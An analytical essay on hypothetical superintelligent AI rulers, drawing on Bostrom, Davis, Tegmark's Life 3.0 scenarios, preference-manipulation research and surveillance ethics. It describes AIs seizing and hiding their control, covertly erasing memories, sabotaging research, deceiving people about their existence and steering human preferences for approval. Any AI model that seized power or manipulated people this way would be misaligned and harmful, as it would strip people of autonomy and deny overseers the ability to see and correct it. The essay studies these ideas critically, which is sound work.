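Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used the name "perverse instantiation" for one way a well-meant goal could go wrong. EA Forum's *Perverse instantiation* defines it as an AI satisfying its goal in a way contrary to what its programmers intended. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, gives the example of an AI told to make people smile. It acts on their facial muscles or brain chemistry instead of on the things that usually make them happy. The AI may fully understand what the programmers meant, but its goal is still to produce smiles.

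An invented case shows why a goal about welfare needs to account for autonomy. Programmers tell a ruling AI to make everyone as happy as possible, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ana, a teacher, scores 6. She worries about her pupils, quarrels with her sister and plays the cello badly. The AI could raise her score to 8 by curing her back pain and shortening her working week. It could also alter her brain chemistry, which would raise her score to 10 and keep it there whatever happened to her pupils, her sister or the cello. Ana would refuse the treatment, but the goal doesn't require her consent, so the AI goes ahead.

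The programmers might try to fix the goal by requiring Ana's consent. The AI could then make her winter miserable and offer her the treatment in February. They might require her to be content with it afterwards, but the treatment itself would make her content.

Suppose the programmers also score Ana's autonomy, at 9 if she keeps running her own life and 1 after the treatment. If each point of autonomy is worth a tenth of a point of happiness, the ordinary improvements total 8.9 and the treatment totals 10.1, so the AI still alters her brain. The ordinary improvements win only if a point of autonomy is worth more than a quarter of a point of happiness. If happiness had no upper limit, a strong enough drug could outweigh any fixed value the programmers gave to autonomy.

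They could instead forbid the trade, as with the non-fungible autonomy rights in *Post-AGI Economies*. The AI would still need a way to recognise autonomy. If it went by how free people felt, it could alter their brains to make them feel free. Ana's case gives anyone but a strict hedonist a reason to distrust a ruler whose only instruction is to make people happy. A strict hedonist might reply that nothing has gone wrong, since Ana is happier than she has ever been.

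### The morality of 2014, or of 1700

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote that he thought Bostrom made the moral problem look harder than it was. He suggested choosing a group of admirable dead people and giving the AI one instruction: "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." They had to be dead because an AI might manipulate the preferences of the living. Davis offered this as a minimum standard, enough to keep an AI from exterminating or enslaving people.

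Davis objected strongly to letting a superintelligence look for a better morality than the human one. It might conclude, like the giant king in *Gulliver's Travels*, that people are vermin, and decide to replace them with something worthier. Davis wrote that people would be entitled to resist even if the true theory of ethics supported that conclusion. He would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out morality for itself. He also rejected the idea that people must accept an all-powerful AI as part of their future, and he would have supported rules that stopped AI research well short of human intelligence.

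The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had published Yudkowsky's 2004 essay under an earlier name, replied to Davis in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015). Davis had argued that an AI able to understand human morality should be easy to make moral. MIRI answered that an AI could understand morality without adopting it, just as people can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a forum post, added that Davis's standard still requires extrapolation, because somebody would have to predict, for instance, what the admirable dead would have thought of tiny robots giving morphine to suffering wild animals. The post described his proposal as more or less the coherent extrapolated volition of some dead people.

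Neither reply addresses the remark about 1700. European merchants were then shipping enslaved Africans across the Atlantic, and many people admired at the time saw nothing seriously wrong with it. A panel chosen from that period might not rule out slavery. Davis's standard restricts only the AI, so people could still change their minds. But if an AI ran the courts and hospitals, its refusals would determine much of what everyone else could do.

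Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had argued against fixing one era's values. He imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Most abolitionists would have been disgusted by marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to this. "But should the past have a veto over the future?" he asked. Under a ruler with permanently fixed values, later generations could form new aims but could not act on any that the ruler's chosen era would have condemned. They would be less free even if that era's values had been fairly good.

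Davis still has a point about manipulation. An AI that follows living people's values as they change lets them change their minds, but it may also have a reason to manipulate those values. MIRI noted that Bostrom, too, thought it critical to tie an AI's values to something fixed at a particular time. Extrapolation has its own drawback, because an AI that acted today on the morality it expected people to reach in a century would leave them no chance to reach it themselves or to arrive at a different one.

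In a passage quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people should make as much moral progress as possible before any values become permanent. Ideally they would have a "long reflection", a period safe from catastrophe in which to debate what to do with the future. Somebody would have to keep the world safe during the debate, which is close to the job Goertzel wanted to give the Nanny.

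## Open control in Tegmark's scenarios of 2017: the benevolent dictator and the zookeeper

The plans of 2004 to 2014 dealt mostly with what to tell a machine before it took power, and less with daily life under its rule. In 2015 two well-known figures in the computer industry briefly described that life, and both based their descriptions on how people treat animals.

Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, published a book that year about automation and jobs, in which he imagined machines farming people or keeping them on a reserve, as people protect chimpanzees and other endangered species. He did not mean this as a forecast. In *Humans Need Not Apply* (2016), a public talk about the book, he described AI as the next stage of automation and the thinking machines in films as a fantasy, though perhaps one that would come true someday. He worried more about unemployment, and about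 the new wealth going to the few people who could afford to invest in the machines.

Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, expected machines to take charge, though not for hundreds of years. According to Fortune (2015), he told a technology conference in Austin, Texas, that the idea had scared him at first, but that he had come to think robots would treat people much like dogs, and that this would "turn out really good for humans". Press reports attribute different reasons to him. In ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*, he says that robots will be smart enough to realise they need people, which was Butler's argument in 1863. In The Independent's *Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak*, he says that robots will keep people as part of nature, which is closer to Kaplan's reserve.

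Wozniak joked that he had started feeding his dog fillet steak and chicken every night, on the principle of "do unto others". The dog ate better because its owner had a new idea, and it could have done nothing if he had dropped the idea.

### Twelve futures

Tegmark (2017) described life under a machine's rule in far more detail. His book *Life 3.0* sketched twelve ways the world might look in the ten thousand years after the race to build human-level AI. He chose them to span the range of possibilities and admitted that many were thin on detail. He wanted readers to decide which future they would prefer, and did not rank the twelve by likelihood.

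| Scenario | What happens | Is a superintelligence in power? |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | People, cyborgs, uploaded minds and AIs live side by side under property rights | Yes, several |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | Yes |
| Egalitarian utopia | People abolish property and share what robots make | No, none exists |
| Gatekeeper | An AI prevents any other superintelligence and otherwise stays out of the way | Yes, for one purpose |
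| Protector god | A hidden AI raises human happiness while people feel in control | Yes, secretly |
| Enslaved god | People confine an AI and use what it invents | No, its human controllers are |
| Conquerors | AI kills everyone | Yes |
| Descendants | AIs gradually replace people, who see them as worthy heirs | Yes |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some people, who feel caged | Yes |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans the research | No, none exists |
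| Reversion | Humanity goes back to early medieval technology | No, the last one is destroyed |
| Self-destruction | Humanity wipes itself out first | No, none exists |

Superintelligences hold power in seven of the twelve scenarios. The libertarian utopia has several of them, and the conquerors and descendants eventually have no humans to rule. In the other four, a single AI has power over humanity. The protector god hides, the benevolent dictator and the zookeeper rule openly, and the gatekeeper hardly rules.

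### The benevolent dictator

Tegmark's book opens with a story in which a secret team inside a company builds an AI called Prometheus and uses it to take over the world. The benevolent dictatorship is one possible sequel, in which the team works out how to give Prometheus the goal of a flourishing human society and then hands control to it.

The AI tries to work out what utopia would be for creatures with the preferences evolution gave humans, and then to build it. It works from a subtle and complex definition of flourishing. Its makers avoided having it maximise the happiness people report, since it could have done that by putting everyone on a morphine drip. Tegmark does not supply the definition, so his scenario assumes a solution to the problem that the programmers in Ana's case failed to solve. Given that solution, poverty and disease have disappeared, machines do all the necessary work,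 and there is almost no crime.

The AI has divided the Earth into sectors so that people can live among others who share their tastes. In the knowledge sector, the AI teaches people as much as they can learn. Those who would rather discover a beautiful result for themselves can have the AI lead them close to it. Other sectors offer art, parties, wild country, computer games, or old-fashioned farming without the risk of famine. In the virtual sector, the AI feeds and exercises people's bodies while their minds explore invented worlds. Many religions have their own sectors, where the AI strictly enforces their rules. Travel is so fast that someone could spend a week studying physics, a weekend at parties and a few days on a beach.

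A few rules apply everywhere. Tegmark's examples are bans on harming other people, making weapons and trying to create a rival superintelligence. Each sector can have further rules that express a moral code, although residents of one libertarian sector are proud of having none. The AI carries out every punishment itself, because a human who punished another would break the ban on harm. People who break a local rule can usually choose between the penalty and permanent banishment from the sector. There is also a prison sector for retraining, and some offences are punished with instant death.

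In the benevolent dictatorship, everyone wears a bracelet or has an implant that watches them constantly and can punish, sedate or kill them. Tegmark introduces the bracelet one chapter earlier as a tool of a human tyranny. There it uploads the wearer's location, state of health and overheard conversations. It punishes lesser offences with electric shocks or with chemicals that cause pain or paralysis, and it injects a lethal poison if the wearer tries to remove it without permission. People in the benevolent dictatorship know all about the surveillance, and most of them think it is a good thing.

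Anyone living there would find that hard to confirm. Tegmark writes that some people wish humans had more freedom to shape their society, but keep quiet because challenging the machine would be suicidal. A visitor would hear approval both from people who meant it and from people who, like Underhill in Williamson's story, were afraid, and only the AI could reliably tell them apart.

Other complaints are more specific. Some groups want as many children as they like and resent the AI's population control. Gun enthusiasts hate the ban on weapons, and some scientists want to build their own superintelligence. Many people are outraged by what goes on in other sectors, fear that their children will move there, and long to impose their own morals everywhere. These complaints do not all count equally against the AI. It protects everybody else's freedom when it stops people from imposing their morals,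 but when it refuses a couple a fourth child, it restricts how they live their own lives.

Tegmark says that because people can choose among so many ways of life, anyone who suffers does so by choice. One of his examples casts doubt on this. Two women fall in love in a sector that imprisons people for homosexuality. The AI lets them choose between prison and leaving forever. If they leave, they will never see their old friends again unless the friends leave too. All children learn that they may move to another sector, so the women had fair warning. But they did not make the law, and Tegmark describes no way for residents to repeal it.

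Moving helps people whose ideal society already exists somewhere else, but not people who want something that no sector allows. Suppose all ten thousand residents of an art colony want to run their own courts and prisons. Moving would not help them, because the universal ban on harm leaves punishment to the AI in every sector. They also have no parliament or court that could grant their request. Later generations would have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since the AI's makers designed it to value the human diversity of their own day. Yudkowsky's objection to giving the past a veto over the future applies here, even though these makers were unusually broad-minded.

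Boredom is the other main complaint. Over time, more people move to the sectors where the AI gives them almost any experience they want, and many find their lives pleasant but meaningless. Tegmark compares them to the hero of a 1989 novel by Julian Barnes, who spends eons in heaven on golf, gluttony and sex with celebrities before asking to be annihilated. People can set themselves challenges such as rock climbing or rediscovering a scientific law, but they know that these are only entertainment. The AI has already done the science and will give them any useful invention they ask for. Their efforts make little difference to what they end up with, as with Yudkowsky's AI that tops everyone up to a million dollars.

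Tegmark may exaggerate how much this would bother people. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and millions of people still play chess with each other. But chess players mainly want a good game, and a machine doesn't stop them having one. A doctor who wants to be the person who cures a disease loses that chance for good once the AI has cured it, even if the doctor is glad that the disease is gone.

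Welfare theorists disagree about how good such a life would be, but less than one might expect. Hedonists would rate it very highly, though somewhat lower for boredom. Desire theorists would rate it lower for people who wanted a say in the law or a larger family. Theorists who count achievement and autonomy as goods would lower their rating the most, but they would still have to count the end of poverty, disease and violent crime in its favor.

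### The zookeeper

In the zookeeper scenario, which Tegmark covers in barely a page, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive, who feel treated like zoo animals and occasionally lament their fate. The AI keeps them because doing so takes a trivial share of its resources and because it finds people an entertaining curiosity, much as humans keep pandas in zoos and vintage computers in museums. It might keep only a minimal breeding population for this purpose.

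The AI meets people's physical needs and keeps them safe. It also provides habitat enrichment, the zoo term for surroundings that give an animal something to do, but only enough to make the humans interesting to observe. Tegmark points out that zoos are run for the happiness of people rather than pandas, so human life in the AI's zoo would probably be less fulfilling than it could be. The AI's interests could conflict sharply with those of the humans it keeps. If it found arguments more interesting than contentment, for example, it would have a reason to house people next to neighbours they couldn't stand.

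Tegmark ranks the scenarios using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which starts with food and safety and rises to needs such as purpose. The zookeeper attends only to the lowest levels. The dictator also offers education and fun, while the protector god tries to give people's lives meaning.

Tegmark hardly explains why the inmates lament, but this ranking suggests a reason. Once people have eaten and feel safe, they want other things, and the zookeeper has no interest in providing them. The inmates could be more bitter because the zoo takes so few resources, and the AI could give them a much better life with hardly any more but doesn't bother. They also know that they are exhibits. Tegmark does not promise them the council or the good houses of the invented island reserve. He does not say whether they may choose their partners, but an AI that kept only a minimal breeding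 population would have to control how many children they had.

He describes a second way the zookeeper scenario could come about. The makers of a friendly AI instruct it to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy while it improves itself. The AI confines people to a huge "happiness factory", where it keeps them healthy and entertains them with virtual reality and recreational drugs. It uses the rest of the Earth, and of the reachable universe, for other purposes. This is a perverse instantiation of the kind Bostrom described. The instruction also leaves most people unprotected, since about 7.5 billion were alive in 2017 and one billion is fewer than one in seven.

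People in the happiness factory might not lament at all, because they would be drugged. A hedonist could prefer it to the dictatorship, where many people are bored. Someone who cares more about autonomy might prefer the zoo where humans are provided for like pandas, because they can at least think clearly about their situation and resent it. Tegmark's closing summary lists the zookeeper among the scenarios with a "friendly AI". That label fits the makers' intentions in the second version much better than it fits the first.

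### The gatekeeper

The gatekeeper's only goal is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. Tegmark credits the idea to his colleague Anthony Aguirre. The gatekeeper is meant to protect a society like the egalitarian utopia, which comes from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003). That society has no superintelligence. People share designs freely, robots build whatever anyone asks for, and everyone receives a basic income. But technology keeps advancing, so without a gatekeeper somebody would probably build a superintelligence eventually and end human control.

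In Tegmark's account, the gatekeeper might start mildly, by spreading ideas that praise human self-determination and warn against superintelligence. If some researchers went ahead anyway, it could discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work. It might use microscopic machines to erase their progress from their computers and memories, and they might not suspect interference.

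Even the AI that interferes least would therefore practise covert manipulation. Its instructions lead it to do this because secretly deleting a memory causes less disruption than raiding a laboratory. It would also have to watch for forbidden research everywhere, using the least intrusive technology available. It would not stop people from watching one another. In *Manna*, brain implants let computers monitor everything people see and hear, and briefly paralyse anyone who seems about to commit a crime.

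Supporters could say that the gatekeeper leaves humanity in charge of its own future and protects it from more dangerous machines. Critics could answer that it holds back technology forever, and might trap humanity in the solar system if travel to other stars required a superintelligence's help. The gatekeeper is also indifferent to everything except its one task, so it would let people torture each other or go extinct, both of which the dictator would prevent.

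### Equal power, different aims

The five questions about knowledge, choice, appeal, surveillance and welfare get different answers for each of these rulers.

| | Benevolent dictator | Zookeeper | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people know who rules? | Yes | Yes | They may know that it exists, but not when it acts |
| What may they choose? | How and where to live, but not the universal rules or the size of their families | Very little that Tegmark mentions | Almost anything, including their laws, except to build a superintelligence |
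| Can they undo a decision? | No, but they can move to another sector | No | They can undo their own decisions, but not the gatekeeper's |
| How closely does the AI watch them? | Constantly, as they know | As exhibits, as they know | Closely enough to catch forbidden research, and as discreetly as possible |
| How well do they live? | In luxury, though many find life meaningless | Safe and fed but unhappy, or drugged and entertained | As well as their own society manages |

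The dictator and the zookeeper are equally powerful. Tegmark calls the dictator's power unlimited and the zookeeper omnipotent, and neither needs anything from people or has to bargain with them. He even calls the dictator's Earth "a highly enriched zoo environment". People live better under the dictator because it aims at human flourishing, while the zookeeper aims at its own entertainment. Votes, weapons or enforceable rights are not the reason.

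If the dictator's aims changed overnight, its subjects would be no more able to resist than the zookeeper's inmates. A defender could reply that the dictator's aims would stay the same. An AI that wants people to flourish has a reason not to let itself become one that doesn't, and Tegmark's gatekeeper is built to keep its original goal as it grows more intelligent. If the dictator works the same way, its subjects may be safe for a very long time. But their safety would depend on choices a small secret team made before the AI took power, and they could not correct any mistakes in them.

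The gatekeeper has comparable technology and an even narrower aim, and the results are less predictable. People under it could build a society better than the dictator's, because it would be their own, or worse than the zoo. All three outcomes follow from aims that Tegmark chose for his machines, so they illustrate how much would depend on a ruling AI's aims but are not evidence about which aims a real one would have.

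### What readers wanted, and later maps

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, ran a public survey to accompany the book. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents answers from the first 14,866 participants. They said whether they wanted superintelligence to exist, who should be in control if it arrived, whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious, what a future civilisation should strive for, and whether life should spread into space. They also picked the scenarios they preferred.

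Anyone could answer the survey, and it mainly reached people interested in the book, so the answers are better evidence about those people than about the public. A random sample of the same size would measure public opinion to within about one percentage point, but this sample was not random. If half the public wants superintelligence, and those who want it are three times as likely to fill in the form, 75% of the answers will be in favour, and collecting another hundred thousand in the same way will not correct the error.

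Some people may also have chosen without knowing much about the scenarios. The survey page directed them to chapter 5 for details, but also to one-line summaries that Conn (2017) prepared for the institute in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. The summary of the benevolent dictator scenario mentions strict rules and most people's approval of them, but omits the bracelet, the executions and the limit on children, any of which might have changed somebody's answer.

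Each scenario must also be accepted or rejected as a whole, so a person who wants the dictator's medicine without its surveillance cannot choose that combination. When Tegmark discussed the scenarios with friends and colleagues, he found no consensus, and people who liked a scenario usually disliked some part of it.

Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a later map of such futures, plots 34 scenarios, of which 26 are ways for humans and AI to coexist and 8 are routes to an AI takeover. The horizontal axis shows how much control humans keep, and the vertical axis shows how well they fare. Globaia observes that most of the scenarios involve surrendering control. This reflects which futures people have thought up and chosen to include, and doesn't show that losing control is likely.

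On a map with control on the horizontal axis and welfare on the vertical, the dictator belongs directly above the zookeeper, because people have equally little control under both but live much better under the dictator. A single axis for control cannot show that the dictator's subjects run most of their private lives but have no say in the laws. The map also has no axis for what people know, so it would put the benevolent dictator close to the protector god, although everyone knows the dictator exists and many people doubt that the god does.

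## Secret control and total surveillance: the protector god and after, 2017 to 2023

The protector god in Tegmark's scenario is as powerful as the benevolent dictator, but its subjects wear no bracelets. It raises human happiness only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their own destiny, and it hides so well that many of them doubt it exists.

Tegmark suggests that such a ruler could arise if the secret team that built Prometheus handed it control, as in the benevolent dictatorship scenario, and Prometheus later went into hiding and erased people's knowledge of it. A government that looks very gentle would therefore begin by altering memories worldwide. Hiding would get easier as the AI's technology improved. Tegmark's example is the film *Transcendence*, in which microscopic machines spread almost everywhere and become part of the natural world.

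### What the hidden helper can and cannot do

The protector god watches everything people do, works out where events are heading, and makes changes too small for anyone to notice. Tegmark writes that if it had existed in the 1930s, it might have given Hitler a fatal stroke once it understood his intentions. It could prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way people would put down to luck, or give inventors useful ideas in their sleep. Otherwise it mostly lets people make their own decisions.

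Secrecy limits how much the protector god can help. Unlike the benevolent dictator, it can offer only technology that people can understand and reinvent with a few hints. It may even slow human science to keep its own technology far enough ahead to escape detection.

The protector god must also let some preventable suffering continue. Tegmark compares this to the film *The Imitation Game*, in which British codebreakers learn of German submarine attacks in advance but act on only a fraction of them, so that the Germans will not realise their code has been broken.

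An invented example shows how many people could die because the AI stays hidden. A disease has killed about 10,000 people a year for decades, and the protector god could cure every patient tonight. Doctors everywhere would then ask what had happened, so to stay hidden it saves only as many people as chance could explain. If the deaths are independent, the total over ten years averages 100,000, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of chance variation) of about 316. If statisticians start looking for a cause once the total falls two standard deviations below the average, the AI can save about 630 people in ten years, while about 99,370 die.

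The AI can save more lives by helping people discover a treatment. In the first year it gives a chemist an idea in a dream, and she believes the idea is her own. Laboratory work, trials and approval take ten years, and the drug then halves the deaths to 5,000 a year. The AI knows a complete cure, but no chemist could plausibly have found it in one step, so the remaining patients must wait for the next discovery.

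These figures depend on the assumptions. Real death counts vary more than this, because of cold winters or changes in record-keeping, so the AI would have somewhat more room to act unnoticed. It would have far more with a new disease. If it weakened a virus before the first patient caught it, nobody would know how many people the virus would otherwise have killed. Secrecy leads to the most deaths where people have good records of an old problem.

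Tegmark compares this with the religious problem of why a good god would allow suffering. Some scholars answer that God wants to leave people some freedom. The protector god allows suffering because people who feel free are happier overall. In the example, it lets about one in 800,000 of the world's eight billion people die each year, so a tiny gain in everybody else's happiness could outweigh the deaths if happiness is simply added up. The patients who die might disagree, but nobody consults them. The codebreakers had a stronger excuse because they kept their secret to go on saving lives, whereas the protector god lets people die to preserve a feeling of freedom. How much that feeling is worth to people who aren't free is a separate dispute.

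### A kind ruler and a selfish one

Suppose the hidden ruler cares nothing for people. It wants as many computers as possible and, for now, needs humans to build its power stations and chip factories. It would then have reasons to behave much like a protector god.

| What people see | A kind ruler's reason | A selfish ruler's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war narrowly fails to start | To save lives | To save its computers |
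| A chemist dreams of a new drug | To cure the sick | To keep its workers healthy |
| Many patients still die | More cures would expose it | More cures would expose it, or it has no use for those patients |
| People feel free | It makes them happier | People who feel free don't look for a ruler |

If both rulers would produce the same events, those events cannot help anyone tell the rulers apart. A person who began by thinking the two equally likely should still think so after a hundred lucky escapes. Most of these events could also happen in a world with no hidden ruler.

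One might test the ruler's motives by looking for kindness that a selfish ruler would have no reason to fund, such as good care for people too old to work. But people would not know how much better the care could have been, and a selfish ruler that expected the test could fund nursing homes in order to pass it. The difference between a kind ruler and a selfish one might become obvious only when robots could do the building and the ruler no longer needed anyone. The builders' records and memories of making Prometheus would be better evidence, but Prometheus has erased both. In Asimov's story, Susan Calvin could at least question the Machines' motives, because everyone knew that they ran the economy.

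### Changing what people want

An AI can also manipulate people without aiming to deceive them. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives the example of a program that chooses what to show people online to get as many clicks as possible over a period of time. What people see affects their opinions, which affect what they click on next. If emotional users are easier to predict, the program can get more clicks by making users more emotional. Its designers need not have intended or foreseen this.

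The program has an incentive to change people's opinions because its content can change them and the changed opinions affect its score. Designers can do little to stop content from changing opinions, but they can score the program on the clicks it would have got if nobody's opinions had changed. That may not be enough, because a program with an incentive to control something else might make the same choices. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds that systems able to influence people easily will often have an incentive to do so, since their rewards tend to depend on what people do. A superintelligence could presumably influence people very easily.

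Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, apply similar reasoning to powerful systems designed to do what people intend. Such a system picks the action it expects people to approve of most, given their goals. It can win approval by serving those goals well or by changing them into goals that are easier to serve.

If a town's residents want less traffic noise, an AI could move the main road for two billion dollars, or it could spend a few months choosing the residents' music, articles and conversations so that they come to enjoy a lively street. Both plans would satisfy every resident, but the second costs far less, so an AI that considers only approval and cost will choose it.

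The residents would probably not feel that anything was wrong. Mitelut and colleagues describe a leading theory of how people come to feel in control of their actions. The brain predicts what an action will do, and when the prediction matches what happens, the person feels that they caused the result. This helps people notice when somebody else has moved their arm, but it does not show them where their goals came from. A resident who decided to stay on the noisy street would feel that the decision was their own. The protector god's restriction therefore protects only the feeling of control, which people could keep even if the AI chose their goals for them.

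To see how people might lose options, Mitelut and colleagues simulated a person choosing repeatedly among four actions. In the first simulation, the actions gave rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100 with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so the average reward for each was 1. The person chose at random 10,000 times. An AI watched, and after each result it moved its estimate of that action's value a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. The person had no preference, but over ten runs the AI ranked the first action best 23% of the time, the second 28%, the third 31% and the fourth 18%, because rewards that vary more make the estimates fluctuate more.

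In the next simulation, the value of each action to the person drifted at random, as tastes do. Without an AI, all four actions stayed in use over 10,000 steps. The researchers then added an AI that recommended the action it rated most valuable. The AI also raised that action's value by 1/200 of the size of the random influence, and one action crowded out the other three.

Such a small nudge could matter because repeated nudges in one direction add up, while random pushes mostly cancel out. After 10,000 random pushes of size 1, a value is typically only about 100 away from where it started, but 10,000 nudges of 0.005 in the same direction add 50. In the simulation, the nudges also reinforced themselves, because a more valuable action was more likely to be recommended again.

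Mitelut and colleagues tried two remedies. An AI that saw only the person's original values still narrowed the person's choices, though less. A hard limit on how far the AI could change an action's value preserved the choices much better, a result they call trivial.

These are toy models. The simulated person never gets bored, asks a friend or starts to distrust the AI, and the researchers built in the AI's influence from the start. The AI doesn't plan to change anybody either, since the change is a side effect of its recommendations. The simulations show how a tiny but steady influence can add up, but they don't establish the paper's stronger claim that AI serving human intentions will necessarily end up changing those intentions. Later experiments with chatbots and real people are better evidence about actual influence.

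Mitelut and colleagues want AI to score people's future options separately from their approval. Suppose a person's goals in music, farming and politics are worth 5, 3 and 2, for a total of 10. An AI that raised music to 12 and destroyed the other two would increase the total. To prevent this, their formula multiplies the new value of any goal that has become less valuable by a penalty factor. But a goal that disappears carries no penalty, because its new value is zero and multiplying zero by the factor still gives zero. A penalty on the amount lost would fix this.

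Influence can be benign, as when teachers and friends change what people want. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and note that people also have preferences about how their preferences change. Someone might want to learn to enjoy exercise and welcome an AI's help with it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most AI systems working with people will affect their preferences whether or not anyone intends it. Designers can already push people in a chosen direction easily by rewarding the system for doing so, but preventing unwanted influence as a side effect is much harder.

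*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes something close to the hard limit in the simulation. It would cap how far an AI may shift a person's preferences, both in one step and over a given period. Suppose a person's approval of an AI's rule runs from 0 to 100, and the AI may raise it by at most one point a week and ten points a year. That would prevent a sudden conversion, but the AI could still raise the person's approval from 10 to 90 in eight years, unless the cap covered a whole lifetime. Somebody would also have to measure the shift, and under a hidden ruler nobody would know there was anything to measure. They would also need a standard to compare it with, which the paper suggests might be the influence of a human tutor in the case of education.

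### Bostrom's freedom tag

A protector god has to watch everyone closely. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) described how human governments might do this with technology not far beyond what they already had. He worried that some future invention could let almost anyone destroy a city, as if people could make nuclear bombs from glass, metal and batteries. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In 2019 that would have been more than 7,700 people, and the police would have had to stop all of them before they acted.

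In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. It constantly uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI analyses the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, a human "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the recording. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how governments could misuse the system.

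The system has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In another version, the system would send an anonymous recording to 100 random citizens, and the authorities would see it only if at least ten of them thought it deserved investigation.

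Bostrom estimated that if the tags cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world would take less than 1% of world GDP. For the 2019 population, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, which is below 1% of GDP adjusted for price differences between countries but slightly above 1% at market exchange rates. He thought the system would probably save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

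Bostrom also warned that surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, or help an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who thought that everything they said was on the record might become guarded and conventional. He considered building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused until an emergency, since it would take years to build and there might be only hours of warning. But he admitted that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on. One safeguard would be to require several independent parties to agree before the system could operate. He did not say whether the benefits outweighed the dangers.

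If a superintelligence ran the tags, some of these safeguards would disappear. Bostrom's officers have supervisors, and his independent parties can refuse permission. A ruler that nobody can overrule would have no supervisor and would need no one's permission. A hidden ruler would not need the tags, since it could use the phones and cameras that people already own.

### Can a machine violate privacy by watching?

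In Bostrom's system, human officers review the recordings that the AI flags as suspicious. If the AI raised a false alarm about each wearer only once a year, officers would have to review about 21 million recordings a day. A superintelligence could do without the officers, and then no human would see the recordings. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone would lose privacy in that case.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government searched huge amounts of communications data by computer. Defenders of the searches said that a machine could not invade anybody's privacy. Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, replied that a machine breaches people's privacy if it understands what it analyses, and that if it doesn't, a person must finish the analysis and so breaches their privacy instead.

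When Müller wrote, almost everyone agreed that computers understood nothing, so his case depended on the people who checked the results. He noted that searches for terrorists are bound to catch many innocent people, and that only a human investigator could sort them out. Against a superintelligence, the argument would have to depend on the machine's own understanding. It also would not cover a machine that understands nothing but is accurate enough to act without human help. Nobody would then understand the information, and Müller holds that privacy is violated only if someone does.

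Véliz (2017) takes the opposite side in *On privacy*, arguing that people cannot lose privacy to algorithms and that algorithms cannot violate the right to privacy, because algorithms are "currently" neither our peers nor moral agents responsible for what they do. That reasoning may not cover a superintelligence, which might well be a moral agent, though hardly a peer. In *New book*, which announces her later work *The Ethics of Privacy and Surveillance*, Véliz also calls imposing surveillance on someone an act of domination. A ruling AI that watched people without their agreement would fit that description even if it took no privacy from them.

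Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, distinguish privacy from security, which people often confuse with it. Security is protection against somebody who uses information to do harm, such as a thief with a bank password. They illustrate the difference with the "perfect voyeur", who watches another person but never uses what they learn to do harm. Elliott and Soifer think the voyeur violates the person's privacy even though the person's security is intact. A protector god would be rather like this voyeur, except that it also acts on what it sees.

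Elliott and Soifer think privacy matters because people choose what to reveal about themselves and learn from the reactions. Someone who wants to seem witty may tell a joke, hear no laughter, and conclude that they are less witty than they thought. This depends on people knowing more about themselves than their audience does, and Elliott and Soifer argue that mass surveillance by AI can remove that advantage. People under a protector god would still have it over their neighbours, but not over their ruler. A hidden watcher shows no reaction, so they would learn nothing about themselves from it. To cheer somebody up, the AI could also put their friends in the mood to laugh, and the person would then form a false belief about their own wit.

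### Watching openly or in secret

People tend to react badly when they know someone is watching them, and some experiments suggest that they react worse when the watcher is an algorithm. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, ran four studies, with 107, 157, 117 and 814 participants. In the first, people recalled times when a human or an algorithm had monitored them. In the second and third, they came up with ideas while a human or an algorithm monitored them. In the fourth, they imagined working in a call centre.

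People monitored by an algorithm felt they had less autonomy than people monitored by a human in three of the four studies, and they criticised the monitoring more in the first three. They did worse at the task in both idea-generation studies and reported stronger intentions to resist in the first and fourth. These comparisons do not measure the effect of surveillance against having none. Office monitoring also differs greatly from surveillance by a ruler with lethal bracelets.

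In the fourth study, people also felt less loss of autonomy and resisted less when told that the surveillance was meant to help them develop rather than to evaluate them. An open ruler could use the same explanation to calm its subjects, whether or not it was true. But they would still know about the cameras and could object, at least where objecting was safe.

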